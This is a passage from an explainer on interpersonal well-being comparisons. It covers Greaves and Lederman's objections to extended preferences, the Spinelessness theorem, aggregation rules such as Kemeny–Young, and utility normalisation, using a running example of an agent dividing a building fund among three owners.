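Let (*w*, *i*) again stand for being person *i* in situation *w*, and let $\succeq_j$ mean that person *j*, when informed and rational, likes the first life at least as much as the second. Greaves and Lederman then state Acceptance as follows, for any two situations *w* and *z* and any two people *i* and *j*:

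$$\text{if } (w, i) \succeq_i (z, i), \text{ then } (w, i) \succeq_j (z, i)$$

If Ana likes being Ana with the terrace at least as much as being Ana with the lift, then so must Ben and Chloe.

Harsanyi adopted this condition as an axiom in his 1977 book. Sen's "identity axiom", from 1970, is stronger because it also works in the other direction:

$$(w, i) \succeq_i (z, i) \text{ if and only if } (w, i) \succeq_j (z, i)$$

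The two conditions differ in two cases. If Ana strictly prefers the terrace, Harsanyi's condition lets Chloe be indifferent between Ana's two lives, while Sen's requires Chloe to prefer the terrace too. If Ana cannot compare the two lives, Harsanyi's condition lets Chloe rank them anyway, while Sen's requires Chloe to leave them unranked. Many later writers credit Harsanyi with Sen's condition, which is the stronger one. Greaves and Lederman use Harsanyi's weaker condition, so their objections apply to both.

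The agent can get the figure of 0.36 only if Acceptance covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. Suppose Chloe instead valued being Ana with the lift at 0.6. She would still rank Ana's three lives in the same order as Ana does. But if she were certain to be Ana, she would want a two-thirds chance of the terrace before giving up a guaranteed lift, while Ana would accept a 40% chance. This difference changes the decision, because the lift's average in Chloe's table rises from 0.72 to 0.80, which is higher than the terrace's 0.76.

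### How rejecting Acceptance can produce a cycle

Greaves and Lederman argue that anyone who wants to base well-being on extended preferences needs Acceptance or something close to it. Their argument uses two principles. Write $\succeq$ without a subscript for "is at least as good for the person living it". The principle of Ordinary Preference Satisfaction is

$$(x, i) \succeq_i (y, i) \text{ if and only if } (x, i) \succeq (y, i)$$

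This is the preference-satisfaction theory applied to one person's life. The terrace is at least as good for Ana as the lift if and only if she likes it at least as much. Under the other principle, Strict Unanimity, one extended alternative is better than another if everyone strictly prefers it.

These principles can conflict, even though each looks harmless. Suppose Ana and Ben are moving to another building, where the top flat is sunny but hard to reach and the ground-floor flat is dark but easy to reach. Under plan *w*, Ana gets the top flat and Ben the ground-floor one. Under plan *z*, the agent makes both flats slightly sunnier and easier to reach, then gives Ben the top flat and Ana the ground-floor one. Ana values any life in these flats at 0.7 times its sun plus 0.3 times its ease of access. Ben swaps the two weights.

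| Life | Sun | Access | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ana under *w* (top flat) | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Being Ana under *z* (improved ground floor) | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Being Ben under *w* (ground floor) | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Being Ben under *z* (improved top flat) | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |

Ana and Ben each prefer plan *w* for themselves. But both would also rather be Ben in the improved top flat than Ana in the original one, since it has more sun and easier access. For the same reason, both would rather be Ana in the improved ground-floor flat than Ben in the original one. Chloe agrees if she gives any weight to both goods. (The example assumes that nobody cares enough about whether a flat suits its occupant's tastes to outweigh the improvements.) With $\succ$ for "is strictly better than", the two principles give:

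1. $(w, \text{Ana}) \succ (z, \text{Ana})$, because Ana prefers *w* for herself.
2. $(z, \text{Ana}) \succ (w, \text{Ben})$, because everyone would rather be Ana under *z* than Ben under *w*.
3. $(w, \text{Ben}) \succ (z, \text{Ben})$, because Ben prefers *w* for himself.
4. $(z, \text{Ben}) \succ (w, \text{Ana})$, because everyone would rather be Ben under *z* than Ana under *w*.

The four steps form a cycle, so no set of utilities can represent them. Ana under *w* is better off than Ana under *z*, who is better off than Ben under *w*, who is better off than Ben under *z*, who is better off than Ana under *w*.

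A theorist could drop Strict Unanimity, but then one life could be better than another that everybody, if fully informed, would prefer. That would be odd in a theory that bases well-being on preferences. It is also hard to deny that people can agree as they do in the second and fourth steps, since this only requires them to like sun and easy access.

That leaves the disagreement between Ana and Ben about each other's lives. Ana gives being Ben a value of 7.6 under *z* and 3.4 under *w*, while Ben prefers *w*. Acceptance rules out this disagreement by requiring Ana to rank Ben's lives as he does. Her own preferences would then be circular unless she gave up one of the two unanimous preferences. She might do so by conceding that extra sun adds little to the life of someone who hardly cares about it.

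### Arguments for Acceptance

Harsanyi called Acceptance the familiar principle of consumers' sovereignty, which is much the same idea as his preference autonomy. Consumers' sovereignty is very influential in welfare economics, though de Vita calls it disturbing in *Individual preferences and social justice*. But even someone who accepts consumers' sovereignty may reject Acceptance. Greaves and Lederman reply that Harsanyi explained why his theory needs Acceptance but did not show that Acceptance is true.

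In his later paper, Harsanyi gives two reasons for defining people's interests by their own informed preferences. First, asking a competent adult to live by our preferences would be a morally unacceptable imposition. Second, we have no rational grounds for using our preferences to define his interests unless we can show that they are a better standard, and Harsanyi finds it hard to imagine how we could show this. He describes a gifted young man, Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer might rightly say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. But she could not call his choice wrong on the grounds that mathematics is more valuable if Peter does not want to decide on that basis.

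These are good reasons to accept Ordinary Preference Satisfaction, but they concern what is good for Peter and who should run his life, whereas Acceptance concerns what other people prefer. The observer could agree that history is better for Peter and let him pursue it, yet still think that if she had to be Peter, with his tastes, she would rather he had become a mathematician. In a simpler example from Greaves and Lederman, Quinn can fully respect Petra's right to order meat because she prefers it, yet he would rather be Petra eating fish than Petra eating meat.

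Sen wrote that the identity axiom could be justified on ethical grounds as "an important part of the exercise of extended sympathy". The axiom is a reasonable rule for someone deciding on another person's behalf. If Chloe were choosing for Ana, she should probably go by Ana's tastes. But that does not show that Chloe would be irrational, or missing facts, if her own extended preferences differed from Ana's.

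Harsanyi also asks people who compare extended alternatives to set aside their own attitudes as far as they can, as a historian with strong political views might try to write fairly about the past. He presumes that Socrates' scholarly values are much superior to those of a pleasure-seeking fool, but even Socrates cannot compare his own satisfaction with the fool's without a sympathetic understanding of the fool's attitudes.

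If Chloe set aside all her own values and used Ana's whenever she considered Ana's lives, she would satisfy Acceptance. But she would then have no values left for comparing Ana's lives with Ben's. Harsanyi asks less of her, drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor's account of how to understand a foreign culture. On that account, people keep as much of their own outlook as seems reasonable and revise it where the other culture gives them reason to. If Chloe did this, she might end up with values between her original ones and Ana's, and she could still rank Ana's lives differently from Ana.

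The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued in 1968 that a person can experience another's situation only by imagining himself transformed into that other person, so his "introspective utility" from it must be the same as that person's. Greaves and Lederman find it unclear what this utility is. If it represents preferences, the conclusion does not follow, because two people can imagine the same thing and react differently. Chloe may need to imagine Ana's evenings accurately to form an informed preference about them, but she need not share Ana's preference. If Pattanaik meant felt satisfaction, his argument would be more convincing, but like the causal argument on that reading, it would no longer be about preferences.

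### An academic's life with a banker's tastes

Greaves and Lederman's counterexample builds on the case of Olga and Neil, who disagreed about whether it is better to be an academic who loves academic work or a banker who loves banking. It compares two lives in which a person has a banker's tastes but works as an academic in one and as a banker in the other. Neil has those tastes and prefers the life of working as a banker, so Acceptance requires Olga to like that life at least as much as the other. But Olga may think so little of a banker's tastes that, if she had to have them, she would want them to go unsatisfied.

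The earlier figures for an academic and a financial adviser show what Acceptance demands of her. With a weight of 0.7 on knowledge, the two careers were worth 5.5 and 3.1. Let the adviser stand in for the banker, and suppose Olga adds a bonus *f* whenever a career suits the tastes of the person who has it:

| | Academic's career | Banker's career |
|---|---|---|
| **Academic's tastes** | 5.5 + *f* | 3.1 |
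| **Banker's tastes** | 5.5 | 3.1 + *f* |

If *f* is positive, Olga sees something bad about frustrated tastes, since she likes the academic's career more with matching tastes. But she violates Acceptance whenever *f* is below 2.4. To satisfy it, she would have to value matching tastes enough to outweigh everything else she values about the two careers. The larger the gap between the careers, the larger *f* would have to be. The figures involve no false belief or inconsistency, so a purely structural standard gives Olga no reason to change her ranking.

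Many people have preferences like Olga's about their own future. Ana might say that if she ever came to care only about work, she would want her friends to drag her out to dinner anyway. To handle such changes, Greaves and Lederman suggest that a theorist could treat each stretch of a person's life with constant preferences as a separate individual. Acceptance would then require Ana to side with the future workaholic against her present wish, which would make the condition less attractive, because that wish seems reasonable.

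If Olga's preferences are rational and informed, Acceptance is false, and the theorist loses the obvious way to prevent the cycle. She could let extended preferences override what people prefer for themselves, but then her theory would no longer be a preference-satisfaction theory of the usual kind. Greaves and Lederman call this the first horn of a trilemma. The other two arise when the theorist tries to keep Acceptance by requiring more of informed and rational people.

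### Tying preferences weakly to what is better

A theorist might say that Olga has overlooked a fact. If preferences determine which lives are better, a fully informed person would know everyone's preferences and the correct theory of well-being, and could work out which lives are better. It would presumably be irrational to believe that one life is at least as good as another for the person who lives it, and yet not like it at least as much. This leads to the weak preferences-betterness connection, which holds for all extended alternatives *a* and *b* and every informed and rational person *i*:

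$$\text{if } a \succeq b, \text{ then } a \succeq_i b$$

Greaves and Lederman accept that this is still a structural requirement. It requires people only to make their preferences consistent with their own beliefs about what is better, and does not rely on a separate list of good things.

Acceptance follows in two steps. If Neil likes being Neil as a banker at least as much as being Neil as an academic, then Ordinary Preference Satisfaction implies that life as a banker is at least as good for him. The weak connection then implies that every informed and rational person, including Olga, likes being Neil as a banker at least as much as being Neil as an academic.

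But the same connection makes it very hard to compare different people's lives. If two lives are comparable, one must be at least as good as the other, and everyone must like it at least as much. So if just two informed and rational people have opposite strict preferences about a pair of lives, neither life is better, and the two are not equally good.

That may be acceptable for Olga's life and Neil's, but one unusual person can have the same effect on almost any pair of lives. Greaves and Lederman imagine somebody who thinks education makes a life worse. If even one informed and rational person has that view, then someone with more education is neither better off than a less educated person whose life is otherwise the same, nor exactly as well off. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-million chance of thinking this way, independently of everyone else. In a country of ten million people, the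 chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. Unusual views about health, pleasure or achievement could have the same effect.

How strong this objection is depends on how strange an informed and rational person's values can be. Harsanyi expects most people's comparisons to be fairly close. If everyone's were, we could still compare large differences in well-being, and only close cases would be undecided. But to get that result, he would need to exclude the rare person with extreme values. He does have a category of "spurious" preferences, which includes compulsions, and he puts the man who counts blades of grass in it. He argues that the more pointless a preference seems, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance.

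This may be right about some grass-counters. But someone can give unusual reasons for disliking education without showing any sign of compulsion. A theorist who dismisses those reasons because the preference seems pointless is close to using the substantive standard of rationality she set out to avoid.

Counting only the three owners' preferences would leave fewer comparisons undecided. But whether Ana is better off than Ben would then depend on who else owned a flat. If a fourth owner with unusual values moved in, Ana might stop being better off than Ben even though neither of their lives had changed.

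### Tying preferences fully to what is better

The theorist can avoid widespread incomparability by making the connection work in both directions:

$$a \succeq_i b \text{ if and only if } a \succeq b$$

Under this strong preferences-betterness connection, every informed and rational person ranks lives from better to worse as they actually are, so all such people have the same ranking. Full Coincidence is therefore true after all, and so is Acceptance. Olga and Neil cannot both be rational. Neil is mistaken if the academic's life is better, and Olga is mistaken if the banker's life is better. If neither life is better, both are mistaken, since each has a strict preference.

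Greaves and Lederman concede that this position is consistent and may be the best available to someone who wants to rely on extended preferences. But the position changes what "informed" means. Until now, an owner needed only to learn about her options and reason well, so the agent could work out each owner's informed preferences separately and then combine them. Under the strong connection, no owner counts as informed and rational until her preferences match everyone else's informed preferences, so the agent has to determine all the owners' informed preferences at once.

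Many shared rankings would satisfy the connection. All three owners could agree that *k* is 1, or that it is 3. Greaves and Lederman suggest that, on a standard account of what would happen under other conditions, the answer depends on which possible world where everyone agrees is most like the actual one.

Suppose Ben shares Ana's view, so the smallest change that would bring agreement sets *k* at 1. If several new owners who share Chloe's view then arrive, the smallest change may set *k* at 3. Ana's "informed" preferences would have changed even though she had learned nothing new about terraces, lifts or anybody's life. Greaves and Lederman make the same point about Robert, whose informed preferences could depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no concern for her.

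The result may also be very different from anything Ana values now. Theorists who want informed preferences to respect her actual fundamental values should reject this version, because it may require her to adopt other people's values to reach agreement.

Anyone who wants preferences to explain well-being faces a further problem, because the explanation is circular. One life is supposed to be better than another because rational people prefer it, but their preferences are rational because they match what is better. Greaves and Lederman compare this to a theory on which 1 + 1 equals 2 because rational people believe it does, where being rational includes having true beliefs about mathematics.

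Someone who thinks that education is good for people regardless of what they prefer avoids this problem. She can say that informed people know education is good and want it for that reason. Extended preferences would then reflect facts about well-being without explaining them.

Greaves and Lederman recommend that preference-satisfaction theorists abandon extended preferences as the basis for comparing how well off people are, and sketch two alternatives. One compares places in people's own rankings, so that Ana with her second choice is exactly as well off as Ben with his second choice. This gives each place the same value in everyone's ranking, as the Borda count does. The other treats the strength of a person's desires and preferences as a basic fact that can be compared between people, which is close to Barrett's proposal. Greaves and Lederman regard neither alternative as fully worked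 out.

### What Ana could lose

Suppose the agent drops Acceptance and decides every comparison between extended alternatives by a majority vote of the informed owners. Ana would rather be herself with a terrace than with a lift. Ben and Chloe know how much she longs to sit outside, but they care a lot about being able to leave the building easily, so they would rather be Ana with a lift. The agent therefore records, by a vote of 2 to 1, that Ana is better off with the lift.

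This is worse for Ana than losing an ordinary vote. If the owners vote and she loses, the agent can still record that she wanted the terrace and did not get it. Here, other people's informed views about her life have replaced her own, so the agent records all three owners as better off with the lift. It finds no conflict to weigh and nothing to compensate her for.

The agent can prevent this by relying on each owner alone for the ranking of her own possible lives, including gambles between them. It would ask the others only how her scale lines up with theirs, as it did for Chloe's table. But if Chloe privately values being Ana with the lift at 0.6, the size of Ana's unit depends on which of Ana's possible gains the agent asks Chloe about. Ben's and Chloe's units are each worth 0.3 in her table, so the agent would get:

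| Ana's gain | Chloe's value for it | Share of Ana's own scale | Ana's unit | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From bank to terrace | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| From bank to lift | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| From lift to terrace | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.67 |

The terrace wins if the agent uses either of the first two rows. The lift wins if it uses the third, because that row's *k* is below 7/3. If Chloe accepted Ana's attitude to gambles and valued being Ana with the lift at 0.36, all three rows would give a *k* of 3.

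So the agent should ask Chloe about more than one of Ana's gains. If Chloe's answers imply different values of *k*, the agent can show her what Ana said about gambles and ask whether she wants to reconsider. But if she understands Ana's answers and still stands by her own, the agent cannot determine from her extended preferences which row to use.

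## Combining extended preferences that differ

When the owners' informed extended preferences disagree, the agent has several rankings of the same possible lives and no single scale. It needs a rule for aggregating these rankings, just as it did for the owners' ordinary preferences.

### One dissenter is enough

Adler proposed a cautious rule in 2012, which Greaves and Lederman call the Strong Pareto Rule. One life is at least as good as another if and only if everybody likes it at least as much:

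$$x \succeq y \text{ if and only if } x \succeq_i y \text{ for every person } i$$

Suppose Ben and Chloe would rather be Ben with the lift than Ana with the terrace, and Ana would rather be herself with the terrace. The rule can't rank Ben's life at least as high as Ana's because Ana disagrees, and it can't rank Ana's at least as high as Ben's because Ben and Chloe disagree. Under this rule, then, neither Ana nor Ben is better off than the other, and they aren't equally well off either. A split of 99 to 1 in a building with a hundred owners would have the same result.

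Much then depends on whose preferences count. Adler sometimes suggests including every extended preference that anyone could rationally have. But if rationality sets only structural limits, the reverse of any permissible ranking is also permissible, so the Strong Pareto Rule can never rank one life above another. Greaves and Lederman think including only people's actual preferences, corrected for mistakes, fits the theory better, because what is good for someone is supposed to depend on what she prefers and not on what she might have preferred. But in any sizeable country somebody probably disagrees about almost every pair of lives, so the rule would still rank few of them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI systems designed to follow society's views face hard questions about how to define society. Under the Strong Pareto Rule, including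 more people can increase the number of incomparable pairs of lives but never reduce it.

### The Spinelessness Theorem

The obvious response is to find a bolder rule, but Greaves and Lederman prove that this is difficult. In their terms, someone has a veto over two lives if the rule can never rank one as better when she strictly prefers the other. A rule is "Spineless" on a set of lives if everyone has a veto over every pair in the set. Their theorem is that a rule must be Spineless on a set if it meets these conditions:

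- Every life is at least as good as itself.
- If everyone strictly prefers one life to another, it is better.
- If *x* is better than *y*, and *y* is better than *z*, then *x* is better than *z* (quasi-transitivity).
- The comparison of two lives depends only on how people rank those two (Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives).
- For any four lives in the set, people could rationally hold any combination of complete and transitive rankings of those four (sufficient diversity).
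- The rule treats people alike within the set (anonymity).

Unlike Arrow's theorem, this theorem does not require the rule to rank every pair, so admitting that some lives are incomparable does not avoid its conclusion. Lottery utilities don't help either, because Sen showed that they add no usable information when the rule must satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives.

The usual anonymity condition requires the result to stay the same if people exchange preferences. Greaves and Lederman think that is too strong here, because a rule could reasonably give Ana's opinion of her own lives more weight than Ben's opinion of them. In their version, people exchange both their preferences and their places in the lives. A rule may then give Ana extra say over her own lives, as long as it gives Ben the same extra say over his.

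Three owners are enough to show how the proof works. Suppose Chloe has no veto over *x* and *y*, so that in some case she strictly prefers *y* but the rule ranks *x* as better. Now add two more lives, *a* and *b*, without changing how anyone ranks *x* against *y*:

| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | *a*, then *x* and *y* in whatever order they had before, then *b* |
| Chloe | *y*, *b*, *a*, *x* |

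Everyone prefers *a* to *x*, so *a* is better than *x*. The rule still ranks *x* above *y*, since nobody has changed their mind about those two. Everyone prefers *y* to *b*, so *y* is better than *b*. So *a* is better than *b* by quasi-transitivity, even though Chloe prefers *b* to *a*.

Independence then implies that Ana and Ben can overrule Chloe about *a* and *b* whatever anyone thinks of the other lives. Similar steps extend their power to every pair in the set, and anonymity gives any other two owners the same power over the third. But two-to-one majorities can form a Condorcet cycle, which quasi-transitivity rules out. So Chloe must have a veto.

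For larger groups, Greaves and Lederman use a 1984 theorem by Weymark. Under the other conditions, there is exactly one group whose members get their way whenever they agree and each have a veto. If this group left anyone out, swapping a member for an outsider would create a second such group, so it must include everyone.

Even with a veto, the rule can treat two disputed lives as equally good, but that is a weak solution. If the owners' disagreement makes Ana with a terrace exactly as well off as Ben with a lift, it should also make Ana with a slightly larger terrace exactly as well off as Ben, provided the owners still disagree. Ana would then be equally well off with either terrace, yet everyone may think the larger one is better for her.

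The theorem also applies to the safeguard of relying on each owner alone to rank her own possible lives. The safeguard is compatible with anonymity, but it takes away the other owners' vetoes over those lives, so it must violate some other condition if the owners' preferences are diverse enough. In the example of the sunny and accessible flats, it produced a cycle.

### Limiting which preferences are possible

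A rule might avoid the theorem if rational people could not disagree so widely. Adler's *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016) examines this possibility for a related problem. Some philosophers hold that one option is morally better than another because a community of idealised advisers would prefer it, and Adler asks what follows if the advisers disagree. He proves that if they could have any combination of rankings of three or more options, only the Strong Pareto Rule, which he renames the Unanimity Rule, meets conditions much like those above.

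With fewer possible combinations, other rules become available. For instance, majority rule works if the number of advisers is odd and their preferences are always single-peaked, as the owners' were when they were choosing only how much to spend on a terrace. Adler finds it hard to believe that any idealised adviser would prefer more torture to less, but easier to believe that advisers could rank an injury, a loss of liberty and a period of pain in any order.

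He then adds a condition that undoes most of the gain. If the advisers rank two sets of options in the same pattern, the resulting moral rankings must also share a pattern. So if each set of options has a counterpart of the same size about which advisers could disagree in every possible way, the Unanimity Rule has to apply to both the set and its counterpart.

Greaves and Lederman also consider limiting the rule to the preferences that people actually have, which form a single combination and so are not diverse. They reply that there would still be facts about people's well-being if their preferences had been different. If the same preferences always lead to the same facts about well-being, the rules for all these possible cases combine into one master rule, to which the theorem applies. An agent's developer faces a practical version of this problem because they must write the rule before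 they know which owners will use the agent.

### Giving up full transitivity

A theorist could instead weaken the transitivity condition and forbid only cycles. For example, suppose one life is better than another if at least three of four people prefer it. Two people rank three lives *x*, *y*, *z*, the third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*, and the fourth ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*. Three people prefer *x* to *y* and three prefer *y* to *z*, so *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*. But only two prefer *x* to *z* and two prefer *z* to *x*, so neither of those lives is better than the other, and there is no cycle.

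This rule cannot produce a cycle among three lives. Each of the three steps would need three supporters, or nine in total, but a person with consistent preferences can support at most two steps, so four people supply at most eight. With four lives, a cycle needs twelve supporters. Each person can support three of the four steps, so four people can supply twelve, and a cycle is possible.

Greaves and Lederman concede that an ordering without cycles might be enough for ethics, because any finite set of options then contains one that no other beats. Impossibility theorems about such orderings assume that the rule treats all alternatives alike. A rule that gives Ana special authority over her own lives does not do this, so a suitable rule may exist. But they find a gap between *x* and *z* so strange that they expect most people would rather give up the preference-satisfaction theory.

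### Letting views about other lives count

Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives instead. They know of no positive argument for it in this setting. Some voting theorists defend it by arguing that rules without it are open to manipulation, but Greaves and Lederman reply that nobody reports anything when the question is which facts make one life better than another. This is a good reply for a theory of well-being, but an agent that has to ask Ana for her extended preferences still needs to worry about misreporting.

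Adler is more sympathetic to Independence in the moral case. When a government is choosing between a policy that favours happiness and one that favours liberty, it would be odd if the comparison depended on whether a health policy was also being considered. He acknowledges, though, that there is a plausible indirect argument for dropping the condition. His example has less force for extended preferences, because a rule that covers all possible lives never has options added or removed. If such a rule violates Independence, this is because people's views about other lives affect the comparison. That could be reasonable, since two people may both prefer *x* to *y*, but one may place forty lives between *x* and *y*.

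Not every rule that violates Independence is suitable. The Borda count violates it, but relies on an option's position in people's rankings. Greaves and Lederman argue that if position is that important, the agent could compare positions in the owners' ordinary rankings without asking about extended preferences. They also reject rules developed by the economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet, which give a special role to an equal division of resources, because no possible life is an obvious candidate for a similar role.

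The rule they find most promising as a model is the Kemeny–Young rule. It considers every possible joint ranking, counts how many pairs each person ranks the other way round, and picks the joint ranking with the lowest total. Suppose seven people compare three lives. Three rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, two rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, and two rank them *z*, *x*, *y*. The majority preferences form a cycle:

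| Pair | Majority |
|---|---|
| *x* over *y* | 5 to 2 |
| *y* over *z* | 5 to 2 |
| *z* over *x* | 4 to 3 |

The joint ranking *x*, *y*, *z* contradicts 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 individual preferences, and every other ranking contradicts at least 10. The rule therefore puts *x* above *z*, although four of the seven people prefer *z*. If *y* were not an option, the rule would rank *z* first.

The rule would still not give the agent a value for *k*, since it uses only rankings and produces only a ranking. Greaves and Lederman therefore suggest looking for a similar rule that works with utilities. They do not offer one, and they doubt that extended preferences can succeed in any case, because of the trilemma about Acceptance.

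### The scaling problem returns

A rule for utilities has to decide how large to make each person's extended scale. Greaves and Lederman point out that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applies here too. If its premises hold for extended preferences, the overall utility of a life must be a weighted sum of the utilities people assign to it:

$$v(x, i) = \sum_j m_j \, v_j(x, i)$$

Here $v_j$ is person *j*'s extended utility function and $m_j$ is its weight. The theorem does not determine what $m_j$ should be, because the unit of $v_j$ is as arbitrary as the unit of Ben's ordinary utilities.

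Suppose each owner accepts the others' attitudes to gambles about the others' own lives. Each owner's extended preferences about gains and losses then reduce to three weights, one for each person's unit. Suppose also that their views have changed, so that Ana now thinks one unit of hers is worth six of anyone else's, while Ben and Chloe think all three units are worth the same.

| | Ana's unit | Ben's unit | Chloe's unit |
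|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's view | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe's view | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum if each view is first scaled to total 1 | 1.42 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

With weights of 8, 3 and 3, the terrace gets 9.8 and the lift 9.2. If the agent first scales each view so that its weights add up to 1, Ana's weights become 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the terrace gets 1.89 and the lift 2.15. Ana's view is the same in both calculations, since her unit is still worth six of the others'.

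Scaling each view to the same total looks fairer, but the agent could also avoid scales by combining the owners' values for *k*, which are 6, 1 and 1. Their median is 1 and their geometric mean is about 1.82, so the agent would choose the lift using either one.

However, medians can contradict one another. Suppose three people value Ana's unit at 2, 2 and ¼ of Ben's units respectively, and Ben's unit at 2, ¼ and 2 of Chloe's. Multiplying each person's two figures gives the value of Ana's unit in Chloe's units, which is 4, ½ and ½. The first two medians make Ana's unit worth two of Ben's and Ben's worth two of Chloe's, so Ana's should be worth four of Chloe's, but the median for that comparison is ½.

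The geometric mean avoids this contradiction but can be swayed by an extreme view. If Ben and Chloe stay at 1, Ana gets her terrace when her own value for *k* exceeds a threshold that depends on the method:

| Method | Ana's *k* must exceed |
|---|---|
| Adding the weights as in the table | 5 |
| Geometric mean | about 12.7 |
| Scaling each view to total 1 | 37 |
| Median | no value is high enough |

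To choose among these methods, the agent has to decide how much weight to give Ana's extended preferences relative to Ben's and Chloe's. It could ask the owners what weights they prefer, but if they disagreed, it would have to combine those preferences too.

### Giving everyone the same range or spread

If the agent needs a scaling rule anyway, it could apply one directly to the owners' ordinary utilities. The best-known rule is zero–one normalisation, which sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1:

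$$\hat{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \min u_i}{\max u_i - \min u_i}$$

The table of the owners' utilities already has this form, so an agent that sets *k* to 1 and adds up the numbers is using this rule. Adding up zero–one utilities is called relative utilitarianism, which the economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived from a set of axioms in 1999.

Another rule, variance normalisation, gives everyone's utilities the same spread:

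$$\hat{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of the person's utilities over all the options and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. Normalizing is attractive because, when unnormalized utilities are summed, a person whose utilities are more spread out has more influence. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord argue in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that this normalization is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. They apply it both to people and to rival moral theories when someone is unsure which theory is right.

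*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes another candidate rule, which sets each person's maximum utility at 1 and her mean at 0. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, reports that their search for a principled rule failed in a certain sense.

All these rules depend on the list of options. Suppose somebody proposes spending the fund on a noisy bar on the ground floor. Ana is indifferent between the bar and leaving the money in the bank. For Ben and Chloe, the bar is as far below the bank as two lifts would be above it, which gives it a utility of −2. The bar has no chance of winning, but including it shrinks all of Ben's and Chloe's other differences relative to Ana's:

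| | Terrace | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Zero–one, without the bar | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Zero–one, with the bar | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| Equal variance, without the bar | 0.67 | 2.52 |
| Equal variance, with the bar | 2.44 | 2.23 |

So Ana could get her terrace by suggesting something that the others hate. Dhillon and Mertens's axioms only guarantee that adding an option leaves the ranking of the existing options unchanged if everyone finds the new option exactly as good as some lottery over the existing ones. The bar doesn't meet this condition, because it is worse for Ben than any lottery over the terrace, the lift and the bank.

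Greaves and Lederman describe a further problem with using only the options at hand. Kate may care much more than John about the flavour of her ice cream, but if flavours are the only options, the zero–one rule treats the choice as mattering equally to both. The agent could avoid this by setting each person's scale over every possible state of affairs. It is less obvious that one person's best and worst possible lives are further apart than another's, although some people will think they can be. But it is also unclear which states of affairs count as possible. And Sen complained in 1970 that without an argument for one normalisation over the rest, any choice among them is arbitrary.

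The philosopher Daniel Hausman used the zero–one rule in a 1995 argument against the preference-satisfaction theory. According to *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hausman holds that utilities are comparable only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom, because on unbounded scales every option is infinitely far from both ends for everybody. He thinks the zero–one rule is the only correct way to compare utilities on bounded scales. But he also thinks the rule is unfair, so he concludes that well-being cannot be the satisfaction of preferences.

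The rule might seem unfair. If Ana could imagine a life so wonderful that the terrace took her only a thousandth of the way up her scale, the agent would give her wish for it very little weight, even if she wanted it as much as ever.

Weintraub replies in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that Hausman's arguments for the zero–one rule fail. She adds that requiring a theory of well-being to support ethically acceptable comparisons would count against other plausible theories too. A preference-satisfaction theorist could also accept the rule as a measure of how well off people are but deny that the agent should distribute benefits according to it. That would preserve the theory but make its comparisons useless to the agent.

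### Strength of desire

Normalisation assumes that the structure of people's preferences has to supply a common scale. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, looks for a scale in the strength of their desires instead. If $s_i(x)$ is the strength of person *i*'s desire for *x*, measured in a unit that is the same for everyone, the agent can simply choose the option that maximises

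$$\sum_i s_i(x)$$

Adding the bar to the list then changes nothing, because it does not affect how strongly anyone wants the terrace or the lift. It is harder to say what makes Ana's desire as strong as Ben's. Williams (2023), in *Affect, Desire and Interpretation*, proposes that this depends partly on how pleasant or unpleasant people's experiences feel. On his account, a correct interpretation of someone's desires has to fit these feelings as well as their choices. But people sometimes want things strongly without much feeling, and the more the comparison depends on feelings, the closer it comes to hedonism.

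Strength may not be a single quantity either. Burdman (2025) argues that desires can be stronger or weaker in several ways, none of which is intrinsically privileged. Ana might think about her terrace more often than Ben thinks about his lift, while Ben would give up more free time to get what he wants. If *k* were 3 when measured by how often they think about what they want and 1 when measured by what they would sacrifice for it, the agent's choice of measure would again determine whether it chose the terrace or the lift.

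People who know each other well often come to agree about which of them wants something more. Narens and Luce (1983), in *Interpersonal Comparability of Utility*, suspect that this growing agreement is the main reason comparisons seem possible, and argue that it is probably not good evidence that they are possible. After years of sharing a building, Ana and Ben might agree that her evenings outdoors matter more than his convenience, but they may only have settled into a convention that avoids quarrels.

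### Approximate comparisons

Perhaps the agent needs only rough comparisons. Sen asked whether Nero's gain in welfare when Rome burned outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Almost anyone can answer that without knowing exactly how to weigh one person's welfare against another's. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that many public decisions require no more precision than this, such as whether to fund disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to stop a deadly plague.

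Pivato also argues that people already compare different minds when they think about their own lives. Someone who saves for retirement, starts therapy or takes an addictive drug is choosing between future selves whose tastes and personalities may differ from her present ones. If she can compare those selves, he thinks, she can plausibly compare at least some other people. The comparison is less reliable for people who are less like anyone she has been or might become.

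An agent can use rough comparisons by considering a whole set of weights, *W*, instead of one. It ranks *x* at least as high as *y* only if all the weights in the set agree:

$$\sum_i w_i u_i(x) \ge \sum_i w_i u_i(y) \text{ for every } w \text{ in } W$$

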